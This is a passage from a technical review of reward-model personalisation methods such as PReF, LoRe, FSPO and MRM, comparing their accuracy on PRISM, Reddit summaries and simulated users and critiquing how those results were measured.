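More basis functions can describe more tastes, but weighting them takes more answers from the user. With 40 answers per user on PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six functions. The strength of the patterns in the SVD levelled off at about the same number, which gives developers an easy way to choose how many to use.

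### Twenty-eight volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on human volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in scientific and technical fields at Harvard and MIT. The paper reports 28 volunteers, although an appendix shows results for 25. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs of answers. PReF chose the first 15 pairs and learned the volunteer's weights from them, using the basis from the 84 simulated Attributes users. Each of the remaining 15 pairs contained GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised version. Volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

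This is better evidence than a simulated judge could give, and it suggests that a basis learned from role-played users carries over to some real people. But the experiment cannot show how much of the 67% came from personalisation. GPT-4o had revised the default answer using various pairs of traits, and PReF picked the revision that best fitted the volunteer's weights. Volunteers may have preferred some revisions regardless of their individual tastes, for example because most people enjoy an engaging tone. Showing them revisions chosen with another volunteer's weights, or with a pooled reward model, would have separated the two effects.

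Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The confidence interval is about twice as wide as chance alone would produce with 420 judgements, so the differences between volunteers are probably real. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the basis may have lacked a dimension that mattered to the indifferent volunteers.

### Other ways to choose questions

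PReF waits for each answer before choosing the next question, whereas a method by Schacht and colleagues can plan the whole questionnaire in advance. The information from a question depends on how likely the user is to choose each option, which is unknown before the first answer, so the method assumes that all options are equally likely. A planned questionnaire needs no computation while the user waits, and a variant updates the plan after each batch of answers. In tests where GPT-4.1-mini chose among four images, the method predicted about 60% of held-out choices after as few as 60 training choices, while random questions did worse as data became scarcer.

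Other systems choose questions for different purposes. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a method that asks which of two screen designs a person prefers, and picks the pairs that best show which earlier users the new one resembles. It then weights those users' past judgements directly, without using basis reward functions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) allows only five questions, chosen to reduce uncertainty about the user's position among earlier users. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) addresses the narrower problem of finding the answer a user likes best in a fixed pool of answers to one prompt.

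*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses no data from earlier users. For every prompt, it writes two answers token by token. One follows its current estimate of the user's taste, and the other gets a bonus for text whose reward is still uncertain. The user picks one, and a small neural network updates the estimate. The user therefore gets a usable answer while teaching the system.

GPT-4o simulated users who each wanted either creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. Scores rose steeply over the first 20 choices and peaked between 40 and 60. They then stayed flat or fell slightly, which Qu and colleagues say may be due to overfitting. Flipping 30% of the choices barely lowered the final score. But this is an easy case for learning from scratch, because each user cared about only one quality.

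Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, combine both sources of information. Their method, CODuel, serves students who arrive one after another and ask 24 questions each. For every question, it shows answers from two of six tutors, such as a rigorous prover and a Socratic guide. For each new student, it starts from a distribution of tastes fitted to earlier students, with a broad component for students unlike any of them. An "evidence gate" lets CODuel use this distribution only while the distribution predicts past students' choices better than learning from each student separately.

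CODuel may also show a less suitable answer if the student's choice is likely to improve later answers. Puech and colleagues therefore measure regret, which is how far both displayed answers fall short of the student's best option. Compared with random pairs, CODuel removed 44–48% of the avoidable regret, while a version that learned each student from scratch removed 27–30%. An ideal learner that used the same features as CODuel but knew each student's weights from the start would have removed 81–85%.

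| Method | Information before the first question | Measured benefit of choosing questions | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | a basis from earlier users | 15 chosen questions matched more than 40 random ones | simulated users |
| Schacht and colleagues | existing image and text features | higher accuracy than random questions, with no multiple given | simulated users |
| T-POP | none about users | larger gains than two simpler ways of exploring | simulated users |
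| CODuel | tastes of earlier students | 0.5% less regret from looking ahead, within noise | simulated students |

Only PReF's result is a reduction in the number of questions. CODuel's small gain from looking ahead is consistent with this, because CODuel is penalised for every poor answer it shows, while PReF can ask questions without that penalty during a questionnaire. But for a chatbot that learns during normal use, information from earlier users seems to matter much more than choosing questions well. Without that information, CODuel's avoidable regret rose by 29–31%.

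Information from other users can also make learning worse. When Puech and colleagues simulated users whose tastes had no shared structure and removed the evidence gate, CODuel had 13% more avoidable regret than learning each user's preferences separately. With the gate, the difference disappeared.

### LoRe mixes types of users

LoRe uses the same weighted sum as PReF but learns its basis more simply. Bose and colleagues freeze an existing reward model with eight billion parameters and train only a linear map from its 4,096-dimensional embedding to a few basis rewards. Because the existing model turns any text into numbers, earlier users do not have to judge the same pairs. As in PReF, a new user's weights are the ones that maximise the probability of that user's choices, but LoRe has no method for choosing the questions.

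LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, so it models each user as a mixture of types. This limits overfitting when a user has given only a few answers. But to represent a user who dislikes informality, LoRe needs a separate basis function that rewards formality, whereas PReF can give a negative weight to one that rewards informality.

Bose and colleagues' best results come from PersonalLLM, a dataset in which each simulated user's tastes are a mixture of ten existing reward models. With 45 choices from each of 1,000 earlier users and nine from each new one, LoRe ranked 93.3% of new users' pairs correctly when tastes were most diverse, compared with 86.4% for a pooled model. These users are an ideal case for LoRe because their tastes really are mixtures with non-negative weights that sum to one.

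On PRISM, Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% for new users with fewer than four choices each, ten points above the pooled model. That figure is unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that LoRe's released code formatted preferred answers as plain text but rejected answers as programming lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the preferred answer from the formatting alone. When they fixed this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the underlying reward model. Bose and colleagues told them that the bug had affected the published figures. It probably matters most for PRISM, where one turn can have several rejected answers, but the Reddit results may need rechecking too.

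### Putting uncertainty into the weights

PReF uses its uncertainty about a user's weights to choose questions, but predicts with a single best estimate of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) keeps this uncertainty. Its method, VRF, turns each of a user's comparisons into a normal distribution over possible tastes and combines these distributions, giving more influence to the more precise ones. For example, an estimate of 2 with a standard deviation of 1 and an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 2 combine to 1.6, which is closer to the more precise estimate.

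Each basis function also has a distribution of tastes that it suits. VRF gives more weight to basis functions whose distributions are closer to the user's in both average and spread. During training, it makes less confident predictions when the user's likely basis functions disagree about a pair. VRF needs no fitting for a new user, because a network trained on earlier users converts the new user's comparisons into weights. This takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for PReF, LoRe and PAL.

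Lee and colleagues trained all the methods on the same small language model. The table shows each method's accuracy on new users. The Reddit test used 150 comparisons from each earlier user.

| Method | PersonalLLM, most diverse users | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

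VRF's lead over the pooled model is nearly five points for simulated users but only one or two for real people. Its predicted probabilities improved more clearly. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell by 68%, so VRF's probabilities are a better guide to when it might be wrong. That could be useful to a system that can ask another question before personalising an answer.

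In this test, PReF scored 94.4% on the most diverse PersonalLLM users when they were in the training data, but only 81.1% on new ones, nine points below the pooled model. The pull towards zero may be part of the reason, since the pooled model keeps the shared preferences that PReF has to relearn for each person. The data also lacked the dense overlap between users that PReF was designed for.

### Separating shared tastes from personal ones

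A personalised model can beat an existing reward model without learning anything personal, simply because training on a new dataset teaches it what most people in that dataset prefer. Eldagla and colleagues built Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) to tell the two apart. It splits each user's weights into

w = w_shared + w_personal

and penalises each part separately. Unlike LoRe's weights, both parts can be negative. Setting the personal part to zero leaves a pooled model, so the loss in accuracy measures what personalisation contributed.

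They applied RBD to Community Alignment, a dataset of choices made by real people in five countries, using 200 users with a median of 225 comparisons each. RBD was three points more accurate than the underlying reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Removing the penalty on personal weights did not help, and neither did looking only at users with more than 250 comparisons.

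To test adaptation to new users, Eldagla and colleagues learned the shared part from 140 users and fitted personal weights for the other 60 from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons. The personal weights never did better than giving everyone the shared weights, and with five comparisons they did 1.2 points worse. On PRISM, a user's own weights predicted that user's choices no better than a random other user's weights did.

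The method can find personal tastes when they are strong enough. On simulated users with planted tastes, accuracy was about 91% with each user's own weights and 52% with a single shared set. When the researchers planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. So PRISM has enough comparisons per person to reveal a strong taste of this kind, but the method could still have missed weaker ones.

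The result may also depend on the embeddings. Eldagla and colleagues, like Bose and colleagues, took theirs from the frozen final layer of a reward model trained on pooled preferences. Such training favours information about what people agree on, so the final layer may have lost some information about what they disagree on. Lee and colleagues instead retrained the whole language model and found a small gain on PRISM.

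### Tastes outside the basis

PReF's volunteers could express preferences about length, formality, humour, engagement, politeness, enthusiasm or confidence, because the basis came from simulated users who differed in these traits. Suppose Ines mainly wants answers that cite their sources. If no basis function depends on citations, no set of weights can express this preference, however many questions she answers. Her reward function would then lie outside the span of the basis, which is the set of all weighted sums of the basis functions.

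The basis reward functions can usually reproduce only part of a new user's taste. Let s be the share of the variation in her reward differences that the basis can reproduce. The earlier formula for a missing attribute then applies, with ρ = √s. Even with perfectly estimated weights, the learned reward would match her taste on only 85% of pairs when s is 0.8, 75% when it is 0.5 and 65% when it is 0.2.

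PReF's measure of uncertainty does not reveal the problem. In the example above, a question about informality lowers the error in the informality weight from 0.83 to 0.64 whichever answer Ines picks. After 15 questions, PReF would have fairly precise weights for qualities she hardly cares about. Choosing questions well makes the problem harder to notice, because the questions vary only in the qualities that the basis covers. Her answers would be hard for PReF to distinguish from random ones.

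Keeping a few random pairs for checking would help, but with 15 pairs, one person's score has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. A developer is more likely to notice the problem by looking across many users and finding a group whose personalised answers keep failing to win.

An unusual combination of tastes is less of a problem. If earlier users who liked humour all disliked formality, PReF can still fit someone who likes both, provided the basis has separate directions for the two. LoRe can only form mixtures of its basis functions, with no negative weights, so it may not fit a user whose taste is the reverse of an existing type, even though that taste lies within the span. Eldagla and colleagues showed this with simulated users. With one basis function, LoRe scored 51%, while RBD, which allows negative weights, scored 89%. With two, LoRe caught up, since one function could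 reward what the other penalised.

CODuel's broad component is similarly limited. It allows for students with unusual weights, but only on features the system already has. To add citations to a learned basis, a developer would need comparisons from earlier users who disagreed about citations, and would then have to retrain the basis.

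## FSPO and MRM: training a model to adapt to new users

PReF and LoRe learn their basis functions from earlier users' data, but they fit each new user with an ordinary optimisation that is not learned from that data. Meta-learning also trains the fitting step. For each earlier user, it adapts the model to a few of their comparisons, tests the adapted model on the rest, and adjusts the shared parameters to improve the test results.

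### Practising on earlier users

Training splits each earlier user's comparisons into support examples and test comparisons. It then looks for the shared parameters θ that minimise

average over users of: loss on the test comparisons, after adapting θ to the support examples

A pooled reward model minimises a similar average loss, but without adapting to each user. Training with adaptation lets the model learn which tastes tend to go together and how much weight to give a single choice. Market researchers estimate the same things explicitly with hierarchical Bayes, while a meta-learned model learns them implicitly during training.

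To adapt to a new user, FSPO puts the support examples in a language model's prompt, and MRM uses them to take one step of gradient descent.

### FSPO reads the examples in its prompt

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) to fine-tune a Llama model with three billion parameters. They trained it to read up to eight of a user's comparisons, followed by a new question, and to favour the answer that user would prefer. In-context learning did badly in Thonet and colleagues' test of small models, but those models had not been trained to use such examples.

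For each test comparison, let h be how far training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one:

h = log(p_new(preferred) / p_original(preferred)) − log(p_new(rejected) / p_original(rejected))

Here p_new is the probability the fine-tuned model gives an answer after reading the support examples. The loss is

(h − 1/(2β))²

This loss, called IPO, trains the model toward a fixed lead, which is 5 if β is 0.1. DPO's loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so it can make the lead too large when labels are very consistent. In practice, FSPO did almost as well with DPO as with IPO. Training draws new support examples each time it returns to a user, so the model cannot rely on a fixed set.

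A new user needs no further training. The model reads the comparisons and writes the answer itself, without a separate reward model.

### How to make 1,500 users

This kind of training needs many users with many comparisons each, and no public dataset of real people offers both, so Singh and colleagues used language models to generate more than a million comparisons. Their main dataset, Roleplay, has 1,500 personas, 30 for each combination of age, gender and region. Most of the questions are requests for recommendations, such as what to do in San Francisco at the weekend.

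Language models tend to give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Ten answers from the small Llama model to one question had an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical in meaning. To get more variety, the researchers first had a model list different viewpoints, such as visiting museums or going on a hike, and then write an answer for each. With several models writing the answers, the similarity fell to 0.71.

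The choices also had to be consistent. A persona whose description doesn't mention food might prefer a vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. When a description was too vague to settle a choice, a language model picked an answer at random and added a line to the description explaining the pick. The researchers also dropped any pair where swapping the order of the answers changed which one was preferred.

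After these additions, GPT-4o's average uncertainty about a persona's choice fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats (a unit of information, like the bit), roughly the change from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split. Each choice could then carry about 0.8 bits, compared with 0.19 for Ines. FSPO therefore trained its model on personas whose choices reveal much more about their preferences than hers do.

### FSPO against a pooled model

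Given the persona's description, GPT-4o compared each method's answers with those of the original Llama model. The test used new personas and questions.

| Method | Information about the new user | Win rate on Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers, with examples in the prompt | comparisons | 62.8% |
| Original model with examples in the prompt | comparisons | 63.2% |
| VPL | comparisons | 67.3% |
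| Pooled model trained with IPO | none | 72.4% |
| FSPO | comparisons | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | comparisons | 90.3% |
| Original model with the persona's true description | full description | 90.9% |

VPL (variational preference learning) compresses a user's comparisons into a list of numbers that the reward model takes as an extra input.

The pooled model won 72.4% of the time without knowing anything about the user, so much of the improvement over the original model did not come from personalisation. FSPO needed all eight examples to beat the pooled model. It won 65.7% of the time with one example, 69.3% with two and 72.1% with four. Training on only a quarter of each training user's comparisons also lowered FSPO's win rate, to 69.5%.

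On a second dataset, the model had to explain things at the right level for 550 users with different educational backgrounds. The original model won 81.4% of the time with examples in its prompt, and FSPO won 91.8%.

Singh and colleagues also report that FSPO correctly predicted 82.8% of held-out choices on PRISM, against 61.7% for pooled IPO. Other methods usually score between 55% and 68% on PRISM. As in EXACT's test, pairs from the same prompt may have appeared in both the support examples and the test comparisons, which could explain the higher score. The paper does not describe how the researchers divided the pairs, so it is hard to give this figure much weight.

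### Fifty people and nine choices each

For the human test, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online research platform. Each participant judged nine pairs of answers, which became the support examples. Participants chose between FSPO's answer and another model's for 11 further questions. They preferred FSPO's answer 68.2% of the time over the original Llama's, and 72.3% of the time over that of a model fine-tuned on the dataset's varied answers. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) reported 71.2% and 72.3% in an earlier version of the study with 25 participants.

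To make the comparison fair, the researchers had the original model write about 250 words in plain paragraphs, as FSPO did, and made sure both answers offered the same number of suggestions. Their significance test treats every judgement as independent, although each person gave several. If participants varied as much as PReF's volunteers did, a 95% interval would run from about 61% to 76%, still clearly above half.

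People preferred FSPO's answers, but as with PReF's volunteers, it is unclear whether their own choices were the reason. The human test did not include the pooled IPO model, which beat the original Llama 72.4% of the time in simulation. Real participants might have preferred that model's answers by a similar margin.

### Writing a description of the user first

FSPO's best simulated result came from a version that writes a description of the user before answering. Singh and colleagues trained this step by rewarding descriptions that were closer in meaning to the persona's true one. This version had a 90.3% win rate, compared with 90.9% for the original model when given the true description. They take this as a sign that FSPO effectively recovers the description. But FSPO also benefits from fine-tuning, which the original model lacks, so similar win rates don't mean that the descriptions match.

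In the paper's example, the persona is a 53-year-old travel blogger who loves spontaneous adventures and values financial security. FSPO generated a description of a thoughtful nature lover who cares more about personal growth than possessions, and a suggestion to volunteer in a community garden. Some of this fits her, but it would also fit many other people.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses a description of the user without training a model on other users' choices. A language model guesses which answer the user preferred and gives a reason, and SynthesizeMe discards the reasons behind wrong guesses. The method tries ten random selections of the user's comparisons and keeps the set of reasons that best predicts held-back choices. The model turns these reasons into a description of the user, called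 a persona, which SynthesizeMe uses to select the most informative examples. The persona and examples go into the prompt of a language model that judges new answers.

With a 70-billion-parameter Llama as the judge, using both the examples and the persona raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena users from 56.7% to 62.0%. The examples alone also reached 62.0% and the persona alone 53.7%, so here the persona added nothing to the examples. On PRISM, GPT-4o-mini judged whether a persona matched what a participant had said they wanted from a chatbot. It found a match 56% of the time for the right participant and about 46% for a random one, so most of what the personas contain is apparently true of people in general.

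A pooled reward model fine-tuned on the same datasets did much better than any of these judges, scoring 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding SynthesizeMe's personas raised these scores to 72.2% and 64.0%, but both gains were well within the margin of error.

For every question, P-GenRM (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes three of the user's past choices and generates a new description of the user, with weighted criteria for scoring the answers. When one PRISM participant requested music, 10 of the 100 points went to creativity and depth, and when the same person asked about moral responsibility, 15 went to philosophical engagement. The model was first trained to imitate successful evaluations by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for predicting choices correctly and for using criteria that matched the user's stated wishes.

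P-GenRM, with eight billion parameters, reached 72.7% accuracy on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, against 67.2% and 63.3% for a pooled model of the same size. Averaging the scores from 16 sets of criteria for the user and eight based on similar users raised accuracy to 75.9% and 68.1%. When P-GenRM used only the eight similar users, accuracy fell to 66.9% and 57.7%. This drop is better evidence of personalisation than most studies offer, because the test replaces the user's own choices with other people's. Part of the drop on PRISM may have another cause, though, since a user's past choices can come from the same conversation as the test question.

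On Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Zhang and colleagues argue that it takes at least three choices to see a consistent pattern. But a third choice adds at most one bit of information, so it is hard to explain why accuracy rose eight points with the third choice and did not improve with the fourth.

### MRM's inner and outer loops

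MRM (meta reward modelling), by Cai and colleagues, represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of two basis functions. It learns these functions together with w₀, the weights every user starts from. To learn a good starting point, it uses MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a 2017 method with two loops.

- Inner loop: take one user's support examples and move the weights one step in the direction that lowers the loss, w_user = w₀ − α · (gradient of the loss at w₀).
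- Outer loop: measure the loss of w_user on the user's other comparisons, then change w₀ and the basis functions so that the same step would have led to a lower loss.

Suppose the starting weights w₀ are (0.6, 0.4) and Ines prefers an answer that scores 1 higher than its rival on the first basis function and 2 lower on the second. With these weights, her preferred answer scores 0.2 lower overall, so the model gives it a 45% chance of being chosen. With a step size α of 0.1, the inner loop changes the weights to about (0.66, 0.29), which raises the chance to 52%. The outer loop then checks whether the new weights predict her other choices better than the starting weights did. If they don't, it adjusts the starting weights or the basis functions so that the same kind of step would help.

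MRM also pays more attention to users whom it fits poorly. It multiplies each user's loss L in the outer loop by

1 / (1 + exp(−(L − τ)/γ))

where τ is the median loss of the users in the current batch and γ is 0.5. With two users whose losses are 0.9 and 0.5, τ is 0.7 and the multipliers are 0.60 and 0.40. The emphasis is gentle, because using only the hardest users made training less stable. A high loss can also mean that a user chose inconsistently, in which case the extra attention goes to noise.

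### Half a point on PRISM

Cai and colleagues tested MRM on 1,287 PRISM participants and 40 labellers of Reddit summaries. Half the users took part in the shared training. For the Reddit summaries, each labeller in the shared training supplied 100 comparisons and each new labeller supplied 50. The table gives the average accuracy for all users over 20 random splits.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
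|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, older version | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Existing reward model, newer version | 60.3% | 64.4% |
| Pooled model | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| VPL | 64.3% | 67.6% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| PAL | 61.5% | 64.5% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| MRM, older embeddings | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| MRM, newer embeddings | 65.3% | 69.6% |

PAL's 64.5% is probably a misprint, since it scored 65.8% on seen users and 65.9% on unseen ones.

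No earlier personalised method beat the pooled model on PRISM, and MRM's best result is 0.9 points ahead. But that result uses embeddings from a newer version of the underlying reward model, while the pooled model appears to use the older one. When both use the older embeddings, MRM leads by 0.5 points on PRISM and 1.0 on the summaries.

Personalisation may explain little of even this small lead. With only one basis function, a user's weight can scale the reward but cannot change which answer scores higher, unless it changes sign. That version of MRM is in effect a pooled model, and Cai and colleagues found that adding a second function improved it only slightly. Without the emphasis on poorly fitted users, MRM scored 64.5% on PRISM, almost the same as the pooled model, and a developer could train a pooled model with that emphasis too. Still, accuracy on new users rose as they supplied more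 examples, so their choices had some effect.

Removing the meta-learning and fitting each user's weights separately lowered accuracy on PRISM to 63.1%, about the same as LoRe's. A learned starting point therefore seems to prevent the loss of accuracy that comes from fitting users separately on so little data, which is useful even if it improves little on a pooled model.

### The worst-served tenth

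Average accuracy can hide users for whom a method fails. In MRM's PRISM test, the lowest-scoring 10% of new users averaged 37.9% accuracy, well below chance. Cai and colleagues treat such scores as a sign that these users have unusual or complex preferences.

However, the earlier calculation for fifty test pairs showed that scores can vary widely by chance even if a model is equally accurate for everybody. Here each person probably had only around ten test pairs, half as many as PRISM yields. The table compares the published scores with what chance alone would produce if every user had ten test pairs and the same true accuracy of 64.9%.

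| New PRISM users | MRM's published accuracy | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9% | 37% |
| Worst 20% | 43.9% | 44% |
| Worst 50% | 53.2% | 53% |

Chance alone can therefore explain the whole pattern. The number of test pairs is an estimate and probably varies between users, so this doesn't prove that MRM serves everyone equally well, but the 37.9% is not evidence that it fails a tenth of them. The differences between versions of MRM fit the same explanation. Removing the meta-learning lowered the worst tenth's accuracy by 1.8 points, the same amount as it lowered the average for all new users.

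Zhang and colleagues sorted PRISM comparisons into 50 groups with similar inferred preferences. P-GenRM's accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across the groups, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Half the groups had 105 comparisons or fewer, so chance alone would produce a spread at least that wide.

A better way to find poorly served users would be to rank people by accuracy on half of their test pairs, then measure accuracy on the other half. The Reddit labellers suit this because each has almost 1,900 test pairs, which keeps the standard error of one person's score to about one point. MRM also scored higher than the other methods on the worst-served labellers, but the worst tenth of 20 new users is only two people.

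### Adding unlabelled responses

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supplements a few comparisons with responses that nobody has judged. It predicts whether a user would like each response, then trains on its most confident predictions.

A Bradley–Terry model only learns score differences between answers to the same prompt, so scores from different prompts are not comparable. It might score two answers to one prompt 101 and 100, and two answers to another 1 and 0. Both pairs are in the right order, but the rejected answer with a score of 100 looks far better than the preferred one with a score of 1. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty on the average of each pair's two scores, which pulls both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5. It then uses the user's labelled comparisons to estimate how likely the user is to prefer an answer with a given score. PerSPL adds its confident predictions to the training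 labels, trains a new model and repeats the process.

On Reddit summaries, PerSPL scored 70.1% for new users, against 69.8% for MRM, 68.4% for LoRe and 64.3% for the pooled model. On Chatbot Arena, with 12 comparisons from each of 19 new users, PerSPL scored 81.0%, against 78.4% for LoRe, 78.1% for the pooled model and 77.2% for MRM.

The unlabelled responses contributed little for new users. Without them, and without the penalty, PerSPL still scored 69.7% on the summaries. Users in the shared training benefited more, by over a point. This makes sense because the extra labels come from the model's own predictions and contain no new information about the person. They can help the model learn the shared basis, but they can also reinforce its mistakes. In a simulation with noisy labels, the gain from unlabelled responses fell from 3.2 to 0.7 points when different language models had written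 them.

PerSPL's lead over MRM grew as Xu and colleagues reversed more of the simulated users' choices, reaching 6.7 points when they reversed half. But with half the choices reversed, the labels are random and contain no information about users' preferences. The gap must therefore come from something else, such as how far random labels move each method away from a sensible default.

The pooled model's score is also surprisingly low. A pooled model scored 67.8% in Cai and colleagues' test, which had the same numbers of users and comparisons and probably used older embeddings. In Xu and colleagues' test, training on the pooled comparisons did not improve on the existing reward model, which already scored 64.6%. How well researchers train the pooled model can therefore matter more than the differences between personalised methods.

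### When a new user is unlike the training users

Meta-learning needs fewer examples because it relies on a new user resembling the users in its training data. Like shrinkage, it therefore works least well for unusual users. MRM's single step covers only part of the distance between the starting weights and the weights that suit the user. More steps would help unusual users but would also fit more of the noise in everyone's choices.

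New combinations of familiar tastes seem to cause less trouble. In another of Singh and colleagues' datasets, simulated users wanted film reviews that were positive or negative, or concise or verbose. For users with combinations missing from the training data, such as concise and negative, FSPO's win rate fell from 80.4% to 73.6%. But the untrained model with examples in its prompt fell further, from 69.1% to 59.1%, so these users were probably harder to satisfy. No published test of FSPO or MRM covers users whose tastes share no structure with the training population. In Puech and colleagues' simulation of that situation, relying on earlier users without a safeguard was worse than learning from each user separately.

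Training on simulated users may also have led FSPO to give each choice too much weight. If a persona's choices are 97% consistent, one choice should shift the odds about its taste by a factor of 32, but for Ines, who is 75% consistent, the factor should be only 3. If the model applied the first rule to Ines, one careless choice would move it from even odds to 32 to 1 that she dislikes humour, and a second choice in the opposite direction would only bring it back to even. Training on less consistent personas should make the model give each choice less weight, although Singh and colleagues removed inconsistency because it makes learning harder.

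Stereotypes are another likely source of error. One of the starting descriptions in Roleplay is a 22-year-old woman from Asia who attends local festivals in traditional dress. Singh and colleagues suggest that a younger person who wants to learn to cook might prefer a YouTube video, while an older person might prefer a recipe book or a class. If the simulated choices follow such patterns, FSPO can learn to guess someone's age from one answer and use that guess to answer unrelated questions. For example, a 70-year-old who learns to cook from YouTube might get holiday recommendations meant for students.

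Singh and colleagues respond that filling out the descriptions with random choices allows for combinations a language model would not have produced on its own. This helps only with questions the original description leaves open, because the labelling model makes no random choice when it infers the answer from age, gender or region.

The researchers also kept to recommendations, where a wrong guess does little harm, and left out political and moral questions. FSPO has no specific protection against reinforcing a user's biases, and they leave adding one to future work. On political questions, the same shortcuts could lead it to infer a user's opinions from a few choices that happen to be typical of their age or region.

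## Eight methods on three datasets: how much users must disagree

Personalised methods often beat pooled models by a wide margin on simulated users but by only about a point on real people, perhaps partly because real users disagree less, or less predictably. Dong and colleagues ran eight methods on three datasets with very different amounts of disagreement. They also tested whether learning individual preferences makes reward models worse at recognising safe and correct answers.

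### Measuring disagreement, minorities and consistency

Dong and colleagues measure disagreement between users by the share of pairs on which anyone dissents and by the share on which at least 30% of users dissent. Suppose Dev and four other people judge the same ten pairs of answers. All five agree on three pairs, one person dissents on four, and two people dissent on the other three. The first measure is 70%. The second is 30%, because one dissenter in five is only 20% of users, so only the three pairs with two dissenters count.

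To find minority views, Dong and colleagues measure how often each user sides with the majority, and they call anyone below 50% a minority user. If Dev rates ten pairs and is the lone dissenter on four and one of two dissenters on two more, he sides with the majority only 40% of the time. A pooled model that had learned the majority's taste perfectly would predict his choices less accurately than a coin toss.

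A user's consistency is how reliably they make the same choice again. Suppose Dev sees the ten pairs again a week later and repeats eight of his choices. If he follows his taste with probability p each time, he repeats a choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Eight out of ten gives a p of 0.89, so even a perfect model of his taste would predict only about 89% of his choices. Personalisation can improve on a pooled model's accuracy only up to this ceiling.

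| Measure | P-SOUPS | Reddit summaries | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated users | 5 most active labellers | 8 reward models |
| Pairs with any dissent | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs where at least 30% dissent | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| Each user's agreement with the majority | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |
| Consistency | perfect by design | unknown | perfect by design |

The P-SOUPS users have opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, so they disagree about nearly everything. In PersonalLLM, most of the disagreement comes from one user, who dissents from the majority on 67% of all pairs. At least one user dissents on 87% of all pairs.

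The Reddit figures are harder to interpret, because careless choices also count as disagreement. Suppose the five labellers had identical tastes, found 48% of the pairs obvious and tossed a coin for the rest. If all five judged every pair, they would disagree on 49% of pairs, at least two would dissent on 33%, and each would side with the majority 84% of the time. These numbers are close to the published figures, so the labellers' tastes may differ little or not at all. In that case, no model, pooled or personal, could predict more than 74% of their choices.

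The share of disputed pairs therefore poorly predicts how much personalisation can help. Eldagla and colleagues built simulated data in which users took opposite sides on only 37% of pairs, yet personal weights raised accuracy greatly because each user's choices followed a fixed taste.

Repeated questions can separate taste from noise, but preference datasets rarely include them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched PRISM for cases where someone had rated the same answer twice. One participant gave 87 points and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices between chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had originally called that answer much better and 59% when they had called it only slightly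 better. By the formula above, 68% corresponds to a p of 0.80. This rough estimate from few people suggests that a perfect personal model would predict about 80% of such choices.

### How the methods ranked

Two of Dong and colleagues' eight methods do not personalise at all. The table shows each method's accuracy with 1,000 comparisons and with the largest number tested, which was 100,000 for PersonalLLM, 35,000 for Reddit and 50,000 for P-SOUPS.

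| Method | How it treats users | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | same for everyone, no new training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Pooled model | same for everyone | 68 → 74% | 59 → 64% | 50 → 49% |
| Retrieval | puts the user's three most relevant comparisons in the prompt | 50 → 51% | 48 → 49% | 50 → 48% |
| Conditional model | adds the user's ID to the prompt | 71 → 72% | 59 → 61% | 51 → 50% |
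| VPL | compresses the user's comparisons into numbers | 68 → 74% | 60 → 64% | 57 → 62% |
| GPO | trains a small network to predict choices from a few examples | 72 → 81% | 50 → 59% | 49 → 51% |
| Individual model | trains a separate model for each user | 74 → 86% | 56 → 62% | 74 → 80% |
| Personalised RM | trains a shared model with learned numbers for each user | 74 → 88% | 57 → 68% | 55 → 86% |

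On P-SOUPS, a pooled model cannot do much better than guessing, and the gap between the best personalised method and the weaker ones reached 36 points. On Reddit, a separate model for each labeller did slightly worse than the pooled model. The existing reward model scored 65% without new training, and only the personalised RM beat it. That comparison is a little unfair to the other methods, because they started from a 2023 language model that had not already been trained as a reward model.

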